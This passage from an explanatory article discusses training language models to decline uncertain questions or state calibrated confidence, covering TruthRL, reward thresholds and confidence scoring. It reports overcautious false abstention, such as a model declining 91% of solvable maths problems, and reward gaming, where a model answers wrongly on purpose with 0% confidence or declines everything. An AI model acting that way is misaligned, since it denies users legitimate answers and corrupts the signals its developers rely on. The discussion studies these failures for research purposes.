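TruthRL uses reinforcement learning instead. The model tries each question several times. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1. Training makes replies that score above the average for their question more likely and replies that score below it less likely. If the model declines once and answers wrongly once, the average is −0.5, so declining becomes more likely. If it declines once and answers correctly once, the average is 0.5, so declining becomes less likely. Under a simpler scheme that gives −1 to everything except a correct answer, both replies in the first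 pair would score −1 and the model would learn nothing from them.

Wei and colleagues trained small models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's average closed-book results across all four sets. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Training | Right, share of all questions | Wrong, share of all questions | Declined, share of all questions | Wrong, share of answers given |
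|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 75% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |
| Rewards of 1 and −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
| TruthRL (1, 0 and −1) | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |

After TruthRL training, Llama gave about one fewer right answer and 33 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. Qwen 2.5 7B gave about four fewer right answers and 48 fewer wrong ones. The paper's better-known figure, a fall in wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, comes from a test in which Llama also received retrieved documents.

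R-Tuning made Llama decline almost as often as TruthRL did, but the answers it still gave were no more reliable than before. On these averages, declining at random would have worked as well. TruthRL, by contrast, clearly taught the model something about which questions to decline.

Even so, 40% of the answers that Llama gave after TruthRL were wrong. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence, it would score 31.0 − 3 × 20.5 = −30.5, compared with zero for declining every question. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 encourage a model to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, so they can't be expected to produce a model cautious enough for medicine.

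A developer can encourage a model to be more cautious by increasing the penalty for wrong answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives wrong answers a score of −λ, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above λ/(1 + λ), the same rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. The paper suggests λ = 1 for homework help, a threshold of 50%, and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, a threshold of 99%.

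Wei and colleagues instead varied the reward for declining to answer, using CRAG questions with retrieved documents. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to confidence thresholds for answering of 25%, 50% and 75%.

| Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Going from −0.5 to 0 reduced right answers by 1.1 points and wrong answers by 7.5. The next step reduced right answers by 6.1 points and wrong answers by only 3.6, so the later refusals lost more right answers for each wrong one removed, as in the invented example. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found, across several models and datasets, that the reward for abstaining directly controls this trade-off.

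*TIAR* (2026) objects that a fixed 50% threshold treats all questions as equally difficult, and proposes a reward for abstaining that changes with the model's success rate. But a model with a fixed threshold will still decline hard questions more often, because it is less likely to get them right. The threshold should depend on how harmful errors are, not on how difficult the questions are. A varying reward might still improve training.

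*KARL* (2026) reports that training can also fail completely, because models given fixed rewards for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions often learn to decline every question. Every attempt then earns the same reward, so none scores above average and the model stops learning. Wei and colleagues' models avoided this, but developers can't assume that theirs will.

*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model abstain partway through its reasoning and gives it a fixed reward for stopping. This could help with the circular reasoning that Liu and colleagues saw on unsolvable maths problems.

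It is hard to say which method is best. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that TruthRL's gains are not directly comparable with its own results because the two used different data, training settings and ways of checking answers. It argues for testing abstention training against options that need fewer resources, such as a better prompt or software that selects which answers to release.

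All these experiments used fairly small models. But Gemini 4 Argon's 4% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience shows that a frontier model can be made to decline very readily, whatever method Google used.

### Rewarding and scoring confidence

A model can instead answer every question and state how confident it is, leaving software or the user to apply a threshold. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives mathematically why rewarding a model for declining to answer can make learning collapse, and argues for training models to state their confidence instead. Its remedy resembles a 2025 method from Damani and colleagues, which rewards correct answers and applies a Brier score to the stated confidence.

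In its simplest form, the reward is a score of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty equal to the squared difference between that score and the stated confidence. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. A stated confidence of 60% gives an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, while 100% gives 0.40. The average penalty is always smallest when the stated confidence equals the real chance of being right.

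Correctness has to count for more than the confidence penalty. If the penalty counted double, a model with a 10% chance of being right would average 0.1 − 2 × 0.09 = −0.08 for an honest attempt. It could get zero by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, score stated confidence by asking how useful it would be to many different users. Each user has a threshold t, accepts the answer if the confidence s is at least t, and loses t/(1 − t) points if the answer is wrong. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the Behavioral Alignment Score for one answer:

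- right answer: s
- wrong answer: s + ln(1 − s)

At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.90 and a wrong one about −1.40. At 99%, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one about −3.62. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states confidence s, the expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), which is highest when s = p. A model therefore scores best by stating its true chance of being right, and a few wrong answers given with near-certainty can greatly lower its average.

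Wu and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, by asking for an answer and a confidence level together. All twelve scored above zero on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, and below zero on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where scores ranged from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o mini. Stating 0% confidence every time would have scored zero, so on SimpleQA users would have done better to ignore all twelve models' answers than to rely on their stated confidence.

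The Behavioral Alignment Score can also differ between models with similar expected calibration error, a common measure of the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. On SimpleQA, this error was about 68% for Llama 3.3 70B and 69% for Mistral's medium-sized model, but their Behavioral Alignment Scores were −2.97 and −1.26. Llama gave more of its wrong answers with confidence close to 100%.

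Asking Llama for three candidate answers, each with a probability, and taking the most probable one raised its score from −2.97 to −0.25. This needs only one response, so it takes little compute. Listing alternatives may make it harder for a model to assign nearly all the probability to its first idea.

Wu and colleagues also tried recalibration, which uses questions with known answers to convert a model's stated confidence into more realistic figures. It reduced Llama's calibration error on SimpleQA from 68.1% to 1.5% and raised its score to 0.024. But Llama got only 19.4% of the questions right, and stating 19.4% confidence for every answer would have scored about 0.020. Being certain about all the right answers and only those would have scored almost 0.194. Recalibration mostly corrected for how often Llama is wrong overall and hardly helped identify which answers were right.

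### Caution in new subjects

A model that learns to decline obscure factual questions may become too cautious elsewhere. Wei and colleagues tested this by training models on CRAG and then giving them GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The original model solved 83.0% of the problems. The R-Tuning model solved 2.4% and declined 91.3%, so most of its refusals must have been false abstentions. The TruthRL model declined only 2.7%, solved 84.6% and gave fewer wrong answers than the original.

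TruthRL's results were less impressive on MuSiQue, the hardest of the factual sets. Without documents, the trained Qwen model declined about 91% of the questions. It answered 3.6% correctly, down from 7.9% before training, and 5.3% incorrectly, down from 76.7%. That is still a good trade for most purposes, but a user who could easily check the answers would lose more than half of the correct ones.

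Instructions can cause false abstention too. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) told three older OpenAI models to abstain when they lacked evidence. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini then each declined one of the ten answerable questions, though ten questions are too few to estimate the true rate reliably.

### Errors that look like knowledge

Abstention works best when a wrong answer comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, but some wrong answers come from associations it learned from its training text. For example, that text often mentions Barack Obama together with Chicago, so a model may say he was born there instead of in Honolulu.

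Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated these errors from pure guesses in Llama 3 8B and a small Mistral model. They blocked the flow of information from the name in a question to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer. If this changed the prediction more than it did for the average correct answer, the error depended heavily on what the model had learned about the name, and they called it an associated hallucination. They called the other errors unassociated hallucinations.

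Inside the model, associated errors looked much like correct recall. In Llama, existing detection methods distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but the AUROC for associated errors was only 0.48 to 0.69. It was also harder to train the model to decline associated errors while keeping its correct answers. After this training, it declined only 33% of associated errors, compared with 82% of unassociated errors when it was trained on those.

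The sorting method partly guarantees this resemblance because it selects errors that rely on the name as strongly as correct answers do. But interventions on other parts of the network also affected associated errors and correct answers in similar ways, so the sorting doesn't fully explain the resemblance.

Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors overall. They made up about 29% of its errors on the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, because the model guessed less about famous people and places. Famous subjects presumably come up more often in users' questions than in a random sample of names, so these errors may matter more in practice than in the test.

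Outdated answers probably cause the same trouble. Ferrando and colleagues found that their unknown-item features were more active for the titles of 283 songs released after the models' cutoffs, which suggests that a model can often recognise that a name is new. But an outdated answer usually involves a name that was in the training data, such as a popular Python library or the state of Pennsylvania, and the model has learned a strong association that used to be correct. Elbadry and colleagues' classifier caught many outdated facts, but probably by learning which kinds of fact tend to change.

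Asking the same model again doesn't solve this. Huang (2026) points out in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* that agreement between repeated answers is not independent evidence, because they all come from the same weights. Hintsanen tested software that blocked an answer if repeated and rephrased attempts disagreed too much or if the supplied text gave it too little support. When two supplied sources contradicted each other, answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini still passed this check on seven of ten questions, because the models kept answering from the same source.

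Reward training has the same weakness, because the answer key can also become outdated. If the key still contains the old rule that a German tenant must sign a hardship objection by hand, the model earns a point each time it confidently repeats that rule and loses one for answering that an email is enough.
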